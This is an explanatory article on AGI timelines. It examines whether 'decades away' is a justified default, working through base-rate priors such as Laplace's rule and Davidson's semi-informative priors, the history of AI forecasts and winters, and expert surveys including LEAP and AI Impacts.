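# Is human-level AI decades away by default? How that assumption is tested against forecasts of early arrival

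## What does it mean to assume that human-level AI is decades away?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have worked towards it since the 1950s, and forecasts of its arrival range from next year to centuries from now. The default view is the starting assumption that AGI is decades away and that anyone who names an earlier date has to argue for it. Many people hold this view, including many who have looked at the forecasts. Fast-timeline forecasts, by contrast, have a median arrival date within about ten years.

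Forecasts published in 2026 differed widely. In the spring survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century at all. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed the work down.

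### Four kinds of default

People who treat "decades away" as the default can mean different things by it. Some mean a prior, the probability a person assigns before weighing the evidence in question. A statistician might base one on a reference class (a set of past cases that resemble the new one) or on the fact that researchers have tried for some seventy years without success. A prior is a number, and probability theory determines how much each new piece of evidence should change it. A prior can favour early or late dates, depending on the reference class.

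Others mean that they defer to experts. They have no view of their own to defend, so they adopt whatever most experts believe, as they would about vaccines or bridges. This default changes only when expert opinion changes, and it depends on which experts they choose. AI researchers know the technology but mostly have no record as forecasters, while people with good forecasting records may know little about AI. Holden Karnofsky argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021 that there is no good choice, because no field of experts is devoted to the question. He said his own forecast neither contradicted an expert consensus nor was supported by one.

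The assumption that human-level AI is decades away is often just a habit of expecting things to go on as they are, though there is a reasonable argument for it. In *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, a LessWrong forum discussion from early in the decade, one commenter pointed out that internet companies had replaced General Motors and Ford at the top of the stock market while overall economic growth stayed slow and people kept going to work. The commenter expected AI to have much the same effect through the 2020s and 2030s, arguing that people see the demonstrations but have a harder time seeing everything AI still can't do.

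In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how the same habit can pass for modesty. In 2009 he had said that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away, and he thought of this as radical uncertainty. By December 2023 he regretted it, because he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He concluded that "one must never use radical ignorance as an excuse to default" to the guess that everything will stay the same. He also admitted that even in hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened, so applying this lesson in 2009 would have widened his range of dates but probably not given him the right date.

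Aaronson's regret concerns the last of the four senses, a rule about who must prove their case, which is the easiest to misuse. The rule determines who has to argue first and who loses if neither side has good evidence. It isn't a probability, just as a criminal court presumes innocence without believing that most defendants are innocent. People easily slide from "you haven't shown that it's soon" to "it's far off", but the second claim is a forecast and needs its own support.

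### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the burden of proof for forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He started from his own first reaction to such forecasts, which was that the claim is wild and so needs very good arguments. He suggested that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually some simple way of looking at it, crude but relevant, that makes it look very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google may have an argument nobody can immediately fault, but there are perhaps millions of start-ups, and almost none of them end up like Google. That base rate provides a prior, and the burden of proof is the distance between the prior and the claim.

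Karnofsky then went through the priors a sceptic might use. The harshest concerns his larger thesis that there is a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history. Humans have lived through somewhere between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance for any given century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replied that people alive now are near the start of humanity's history. If humanity has a 10 percent chance of launching a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He conceded that this was still roughly a hundred times too low to support his thesis. He argued that the present is unusual enough to make up the difference, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the rest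 of history, and the entire effort to build AI has taken place within one lifetime.

Economic growth is a stronger reason for scepticism. World output has grown by a few percent a year for 200 years, and the AI Karnofsky had in mind might raise that rate to 100 percent or more. He replied that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run of history, and that projecting this acceleration forward gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warned against relying on the projection. He also acknowledged that the steady-growth argument made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier. He was less persuaded by the common complaint that AI is always overhyped. Expectations were too high between 1956 and 1973, but few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that, so there is no long record of failed forecasts to count against a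 new one.

Tom Davidson's most useful prior is based only on how long people have tried to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they haven't succeeded. It gives 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky's own figures for transformative AI by the same dates were more than 10 percent, about 50 percent and about two-thirds. A probability of 13 percent is odds of about 0.15 to 1, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, so to get from Davidson's figure for 2060 to his own, Karnofsky needs evidence about seven times as likely if the technology arrives by then as if it doesn't. Going from 8 to 10 percent by 2036 requires a factor of only about 1.3.

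This is why he didn't think forecasts like his faced an enormous burden of proof. A forecast centred on 2027 needs stronger evidence. If the 8 percent is spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2036, about 3 percent falls by the end of 2027, and raising that to 50 percent means multiplying the odds by about thirty. Evidence can be that strong, but it has to be specifically about AI. General remarks about how unusual the century is aren't enough.

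### Two claims to the same default

Karnofsky at least accepted that the initial burden of proof falls on the person predicting transformative AI. In the LessWrong discussion, two forecasters disagreed about that too. The first opened the discussion by addressing people with "long" timelines, meaning 20 years or more. The other, Richard Ngo, objected that this label made a radical position sound like general agreement. He said the most comprehensive investigation then available gave a median about 35 years away, and surveys of machine-learning experts gave even later dates. The first forecaster replied that if "long" implies a consensus, so does calling a ten-year forecast "short", and that among people whose views deserved respect, the medians ranged from about 2 to 40 years away.

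Each also suspected that the majority the other cited was partly an illusion. Ngo worried about information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it, with little public argument to support it. His opponent thought cascades mostly pushed dates later, and argued that people with timelines under 15 years often kept quiet about them, that early dates carried more stigma, and that in an informal poll people's "inside views" gave earlier dates than their all-things-considered views. The opponent called the poll and the silence weak evidence, which seems right. Ngo's case was easier for an outsider to check, since he could point to a report and to surveys, while his opponent relied on a private judgement about who was reasonable. They ended by agreeing to use numbers instead of "short" and "long".

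### A timeline is a distribution

Even a number is shorthand. A timeline is a probability distribution: it assigns a probability to each year in which a milestone might arrive, and some to its never arriving. The curve usually leans to one side, because it can't begin before today but can trail off over decades. The modal year is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the probability reaches 50 percent. In a right-skewed curve, with its long tail of late dates, the two can sit well apart, as in this invented forecast from the start of 2025:

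| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 9% | 12% |
| 2027 | 14% | 26% |
| 2028 | 11% | 37% |
| 2029 | 8% | 45% |
| 2030 | 7% | 52% |
| 2031 | 6% | 58% |
| 2032 | 5% | 63% |
| 2033–2040 | 17% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

The forecast's modal year is 2027 and its median falls in 2030. Someone who holds this forecast thinks the milestone is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year, but still sees a 74 percent chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2027. If it hasn't, and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the remaining probabilities all grow by the same proportion so that they total 100 percent. The median then moves to the end of 2032, so a forecast can move about two years later without the forecaster changing their mind.

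In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031 when the story was published, and by January 2026 they had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Several newspapers, including The Guardian, exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved by comparing the old modal year with a new prediction of a different kind. The mistake was easy to make. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that the median had moved later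 by the time they published.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord used Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 to argue that no single year can sum up such a forecast. The curve peaked in 2028, with only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its middle 80 percent ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with a middle 80 percent of 3 to 100 years away. He suspects that a substantial amount of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar curves, with one saying that the world could change within a few years and another that it probably won't. Both statements are true on his distribution, and would also be true on those of many people who hold the default view.

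### The same expectation, different dates

Forecasters also attach their dates to different events. These are the main ones:

| Milestone | What has to be true | Includes physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in the expert panel's definition | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
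| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can take over every human job | Yes |
| Full automation of remote work | AI can replace humans in jobs that people now do entirely remotely (some forecasters set the bar at 99% of them) | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team without AI | No |
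| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |

People can agree about what AI will do and when, yet give different dates for human-level AI because they define it differently. Suppose two people both expect AI to take over AI research in 2030, to handle any remote job by 2034, and to have enough cheap robots for all physical work by 2048. The one who thinks of research will say human-level AI arrives in 2030, while the one who thinks of plumbers and nurses will say 2048. Dates for the broadest milestone can be very late. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave even odds of AI automating all human jobs by 2116.

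Even one person's forecasts can differ by years depending on the milestone. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035, but his median for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the Automated Coder arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Milestone labels and definitions also vary between the project's reports. Its earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, defined a superhuman AI researcher by ability rather than by a company's choice, as a system that could do the best human researcher's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

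Definitions account for part of the gap between 2050 and 2027. The panel's AGI has to be on sale and reasonably cheap, and panellists were predicting when more than half of them would agree that it existed, which could take a while. But TED-AI requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, so the two groups also disagree about what will happen.

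Nobody can measure the distance to any of these milestones directly, so forecasters work from things they can count. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put it at 3 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4, nearly seventy times as many. Another is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, which lets people compare models over time. A good score doesn't guarantee the ability people care about. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that an AI could meet the definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. The definition may also be too strict, since it includes robotics, where progress has lagged.

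### "Long" timelines have shrunk

The default view has been moving toward earlier dates. In "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an April 2025 essay in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner recalled that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so preparations should begin. Their opponents said there was no evidence that it would come in the next 30. By 2025, according to Forethought's summary of her argument, many staunch proponents of long timelines were themselves saying 10 or 20 years. Some of the best-known forecasters of early arrival had shortened their own timelines before then. The AI Futures Project reconstructs Kokotajlo's 2018 median as roughly 2070.

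Some readers disagreed with Toner. One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum said that timelines had shrunk among people she knew of in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs and answered "not in our lifetimes". A commenter on Toner's newsletter argued that the burden of proof still lay with those who expect AGI soon, citing a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. Those doubts are about current methods, and they imply late dates only if better methods are slow to appear.

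Forecasts have continued to move earlier since then. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, but noted that many sceptics remained. Toner illustrated the change with an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a better than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. The expert panel with the 2050 median, now considered cautious, puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at about one in five.

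## What does the history of AI research suggest on its own?

The simplest argument for the default view requires no knowledge of how AI works. Building human-level AI has been one of the central aims of AI research since the field began at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, but after seventy years nobody has done it. A long run of failure is a reason to expect more failure, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how strong that reason is.

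### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. He then updated that assumption on the record of sunrises, which gave him a formula called the rule of succession. AGI is the reverse case, since every trial so far has failed.

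The chance of building AGI in any one year is uncertain, and statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a chance with a beta distribution. The version needed here, Beta(1, b), has one adjustable number, b. The distribution's average, 1/(1 + b), is also the chance of success in the first year. Setting b to 1 gives Laplace's assumption and a first-year chance of 1 in 2, while setting it to 299 gives 1 in 300.

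Each failed year makes low values of p more believable, and the update amounts to adding 1 to b. After n failures, the chance that the next year fails too is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). The chance that m more years all fail is a product of m such fractions:

(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m) = (b + n)/(b + n + m)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves only the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

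Chance of AGI within m more years = m/(b + n + m)

By 2026, AI research has gone 70 years without reaching human-level AI, so n is 70. With Laplace's b of 1, the chance of human-level AI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent after b + n years, so the median is 71 years off, near the end of the century. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in 300, b is 299, the chance in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6 percent, and the median is 369 years off.

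Both answers fit the default view, but Laplace's starting assumption is hard to defend. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of work and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. Davidson (2021) rejected it for this reason in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the report behind the prior that Karnofsky used. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and someone who starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure.

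The lower figure has a different weakness, in that it depends very little on history. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the probability of seventy straight failures was 299/369, or 81 percent, so seeing them lowers the yearly chance only to about 1 in 370. An estimate of 2.6 percent therefore mostly reflects how hard someone thinks the problem looked in 1956. Davidson similarly concluded that a probability much below 5 percent for AGI by 2036 has to come from having expected, before anyone began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The long record of failure is a decent argument against near-certainty that AGI is close, but it can't by itself make AGI very unlikely.

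### Counting effort instead of years

Research effort seems a more natural unit than calendar years, because very few people worked on AI in the late 1950s, and a year of their work surely had less chance of producing AGI than a year of work by today's field. Suppose the next decade supplies as much research effort as all earlier history. If the effort so far counts as seventy trials, the next ten years contain seventy more, and the same formula gives a probability of AGI in that decade of 70/141 with Laplace's assumption and 70/439 with a first-year chance of 1 in 300.

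| First-year chance | AGI in the next ten years, counting years | Median wait, counting years | AGI in the next ten years, if they supply as much effort as all earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% | 71 years | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 169 years | 29% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 369 years | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1,069 years | 6% |

The assumption about effort is plausible. Davidson estimated from two decades of peer-reviewed papers that AI research grew about 11 percent a year. At that rate, the running total doubles in less than seven years.

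The last column has a serious problem, though. If total effort doubles every decade and the first-year chance is high, the formula gives about 50 percent for the next decade whenever anyone applies it. It would have done so in 1976, and it would still do so after a thousand years of failure if effort kept doubling. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reached a similar conclusion by counting people. If the number of people interested in AI's arrival grows exponentially, most of them live shortly before it arrives, and the typical one lives a single doubling before. People in every earlier generation could have said this about themselves, and so far they would have been wrong.

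### How Davidson chose his numbers

Davidson avoided this by treating every 1 percent increase in total effort as one trial. Going from a thousand researcher-years to two thousand then counts for as much as going from one million to two million. This suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI will take, and it fits a popular economic model of how research produces progress.

He still needed a starting belief, and he took it from other technologies. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. He most trusted comparisons with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Because successes are easier to list than failures, he cautiously estimated that a technology in this group has a 25 percent chance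 of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to a 1 in 300 chance in the first year.

His other reference classes mostly set upper limits on the first-year chance of AGI. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he put it below 1 in 130. Scientists are also pursuing several world-changing technologies at once, and if each had a first-year chance above 1 in 100, more would succeed per decade than he found believable. The best data were on notable mathematical conjectures. About 1 in 170 of the unsolved ones is resolved each year, but he doubted that resolving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He chose an estimate of 1 in 300, favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and described all of these arguments as fairly weak.

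The start date matters less than one might expect. Counting in calendar years, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a 4.2 percent chance of human-level AI between the end of 2020 and 2036 if the count starts in 1956, and 4.8 percent if it starts in 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computing became affordable. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since society began, cuts the figure to 0.2 percent, but only because a year in the Bronze Age then counts as much as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the time before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the figure rose to about 3 percent.

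The choice of what counts as one trial matters more. Davidson considered 1 in 300 fair for a field growing at an ordinary pace, taken to be 4.3 percent a year, the long-run growth rate of American research as a whole. If AI research grows at 11 percent a year, each year counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The sixteen years to 2036 become about forty, the 64 failed years become about 160, and the estimated probability rises from 4 percent to 8 percent. This method counts a decade that doubles total effort as about sixteen ordinary years, whereas the absolute count treated it as seventy, so the 16 percent in the table drops to 3 or 4 percent.

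He also counted increases in the computing power used to train the largest system. Progress in image recognition suggested that one doubling of research effort is equivalent to about five doublings of compute. That gave a 7 percent chance by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and 13 percent if it costs $100 billion. Rough comparisons with the computation in brains and in evolution raised his central estimate using this measure to 15 percent.

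Davidson's final estimate combines all of these. He gave 30 percent weight each to years, research effort and compute, and 10 percent to AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for how well each fit the failure to develop AGI so far. This produced the probabilities Karnofsky quoted, 8 percent by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent). Davidson also calculated that the 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025. It didn't arrive, so 4.6 percent is the better number to compare with current forecasts, at least for someone who has learned nothing else about AI since 2021.

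### Does the choice of trial settle the answer?

The central figures for the three units are 4, 8 and 15 percent, so the choice of unit matters, but choosing between units of time, such as months and years, now makes almost no difference. That choice mattered more in 1956, when Laplace's assumption gave an 83 percent chance of success in the first decade with two-year trials, 91 percent with one-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials. After seventy years of failure, the same assumption gives 12.5 percent for the next ten years when counting in months and 12.3 percent when counting in years. A forecaster can avoid the difference from the start by first deciding how likely success was over some long period, such as a century, and working back to a chance per trial, as Davidson did.

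The choice between time, effort and compute changes the result by roughly a factor of four. That choice depends on what drives progress, which people can debate with evidence. The first-year chance makes a larger difference. Lowering it from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000 reduces the calendar-year figure for 2036 from 12 percent to 0.5 percent.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the method from the research group Epoch AI, called the approach useless, arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" of building AGI would be, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson's defence is that nobody has to believe in the trials. In the formula, b is also the median number of years that a person in 1956 would have expected the work to take, so choosing b means estimating how hard the project looked then. That question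 makes sense, but the evidence for choosing 299 over 99 or 999 is thin, and anyone who quotes the 8 percent without its range is overstating what the method can do.

The formula also makes the first year of research the most likely one for AGI, which can't be right for a project with many parts. Davidson therefore tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. Keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent, he found that requiring two achievements raised the calendar-year figure for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9 percent. The figure rises because the added requirements shift probability from the early decades, which have already passed, to later ones.

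These versions leave open how many parts remain. Suppose instead we know that three independent parts are missing and that each has been an unsolved problem since 1956. Even on Laplace's generous assumption, each has only a 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036, and the chance of solving all three is under 1 percent. A sceptic with a list of missing abilities is making roughly this argument. It depends heavily on the parts being independent, because a method that supplies one missing ability may well supply the others.

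### What the count leaves out

Deciding how many parts remain requires looking at what actual AI systems can do, which Davidson deliberately ruled out. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who received only annual updates on the inputs to AI research and on whether AGI existed yet.

In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI couldn't run a company, write a novel or do scientific research, and he didn't expect it to catch up within a few years. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so the same omission may now make the figures too low.

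Davidson thought the method loses much of its value when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. His example is the next iPhone, for which a base rate is no use once Apple has announced the date. The weight that history deserves therefore depends on whether anyone can measure progress towards AGI. A few percent per decade is a reasonable estimate if nobody can, but if growth in compute or in the length of tasks AI completes is a fair measure, the seventy years of failure soon stop mattering much.

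### The early predictions

People also draw a different lesson from the history, about the forecasters. AI's builders have promised human-level machines before, so perhaps everyone should discount their promises now.

The best-known case is Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for an Open Philanthropy review, found it in a 1960 piece. Simon, one of the founders of the field, also said that people would keep an economic edge in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. His forecast therefore fell short of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. Even so, his technical claim failed badly, whether it dates from 1960 or 1965.

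Other pioneers' forecasts were little better. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that if a really useful artificial brain came within a century, it would take about twenty years. Eleven years later, in 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, about fifteen years after his earlier date. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

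The most extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many other reasons to distrust the article. Its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel about the Moon for months.

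The optimists didn't speak for everyone in the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. The last group turned out to be right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that these researchers' predictions were more cautious than the famous public statements, and apparently not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys.

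### What happened in the AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse after high expectations. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the American military research agency DARPA cut its spending at about the same time. Historians disagree about how severe this winter was, and one whom Muehlhauser consulted describes 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

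The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. One of them was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then it too declined. Senior AI scientists had already warned their colleagues against overselling at a 1984 panel, where the phrase "AI winter" originated.

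Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement in this second cycle was mainly about commercial products, and the collection of predictions he examined contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. The cycle therefore doesn't count as another failed forecast of AGI. This fits Karnofsky's point that there is no long record of such failures.

### Should early overoptimism count against later forecasts?

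The usual statistical case for discounting forecasts of early arrival comes from a 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala, who gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away.

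This is good evidence that a bare date from an expert is unreliable, but weaker evidence that AI is far off. Someone who correctly predicted human-level AI twenty years before it arrived would also say "twenty years", so a forecast can resemble the failed ones and still be true. AI Impacts pointed out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions isn't the same as comparing old ones with new ones. The sample was also narrow. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser sorted from a collection of this kind, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

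Even if the study is right that forecasters name early dates almost regardless of the truth, an early forecast can still be weak evidence for early AGI. Suppose forecasters predict AGI within ten years 60 percent of the time when it is coming by then, and 50 percent of the time when it isn't. Hearing such a forecast should then raise a probability of 12 percent to about 14 percent. It should lower the probability only if forecasters make this prediction more often when it is false than when it is true. Someone who has already lowered their estimate because seventy years have passed without AGI, and lowers it again because past predictions of AGI were wrong, is also counting much of the same evidence twice.

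The better argument for discounting forecasts of early arrival is about motives. In 1982 the AI researcher Patrick Winston said that when money was hard to get, the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Companies that need investors face the same temptation today. That is a reason to give less weight to their announcements, but not to forecasts whose data and calculations outsiders can check.

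The early forecasts contained very little that could be checked. In 1961 Minsky thought it unlikely but possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Forecasters who start from the amount of computing a brain might need can still be badly wrong, but they are unlikely to think such a slow machine might be enough.

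Confident denials have also proved wrong. According to Big Think, Albert Einstein said in 1934 that there was no sign nuclear energy would ever be obtainable, and the radio pioneer Lee de Forest dismissed a manned journey to the Moon in 1957, twelve years before the landing. These anecdotes are hand-picked, like the favourite quotations from Simon and Minsky, and nobody keeps a list of the denials that held up. Recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. For example, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists a forecast that AI would prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066, which it was doing by 2026.

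Some early sceptics were right and could explain why. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in a report for the think tank RAND. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but concluded that it was largely correct. He guessed that he might have believed the optimists of the time after less than fifteen hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than forty.

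Dreyfus's successful criticisms applied to programs that followed hand-written symbolic rules, though he often wrote as if they applied to every digital computer. Modern systems learn from data and have much in common with the machine Shannon thought was missing. A sceptic in 2026 who cites Dreyfus's success still has to show that today's systems share the faults Dreyfus found.

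## What do researchers and forecasters expect when surveyed?

Base rates leave out what people have learned about AI by working on it. People outside the field can draw on that knowledge by asking experts. Many people who hold the default view get expert opinion secondhand, from a headline about what most AI researchers believe.

The most detailed recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts precise enough to check against later events. The institute puts many of the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

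### What LEAP's median of 2050 means

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked two questions about AGI. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. AGI here means a reasonably cheap commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The benchmark is how professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if people become more productive.

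The median expert's answer to the first question was 80 percent. The median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Those dates all assume that the panel does recognise AGI this century, so turning them into plain probabilities means multiplying by 0.8:

| By | If the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
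| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' unconditional median is about 2057, because the right-hand column reaches 50 percent when the middle column reaches 62.5 percent, halfway between its figures for 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2047 is half of that, or about 40 percent.

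This arithmetic is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI this century at 95, 80 and 30 percent, and the chance of it by 2039, if it comes at all, at 60, 10 and 25 percent. The medians are 80 and 25, which multiply to 20 percent. But multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives 57, 8 and 7.5 percent, and the median of those is 8. If the same three people had answered the second question with 25, 60 and 10 percent, the median would be 24. Real panels are probably more like the second case, since people who doubt that AGI will come this century usually also expect it late. One in five is therefore a fair estimate of the panel's median chance of AGI by 2039, give or take several percentage points.

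The dates are for when panellists agree that a system qualifies, so an expert who expects a qualifying system in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it qualifies, should answer 2045. Panellists would have plenty to argue about, because failing at a single occupation is enough to disqualify a system.

An earlier LEAP question with similar wording caused confusion. The panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A later correction explained that panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid".

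### Ten years of asking AI researchers

LEAP's dates resemble those from older surveys. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They had published a short version of the results in 2014.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has asked nearly identical questions of people who publish at leading AI venues. As a group, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date had dropped to 2047 in autumn 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38, then to 24. The thirteen-year drop in the date came between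 the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

Forecasts for narrower abilities changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 specific tasks in common, and on average researchers in 2023 expected AI to manage them only one year earlier than those in 2022 had. For 11 of the tasks, the expected date moved later. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of how far away HLMI was. If they had estimated its arrival by adding up the steps that lead to it, their HLMI and task forecasts should have moved roughly together.

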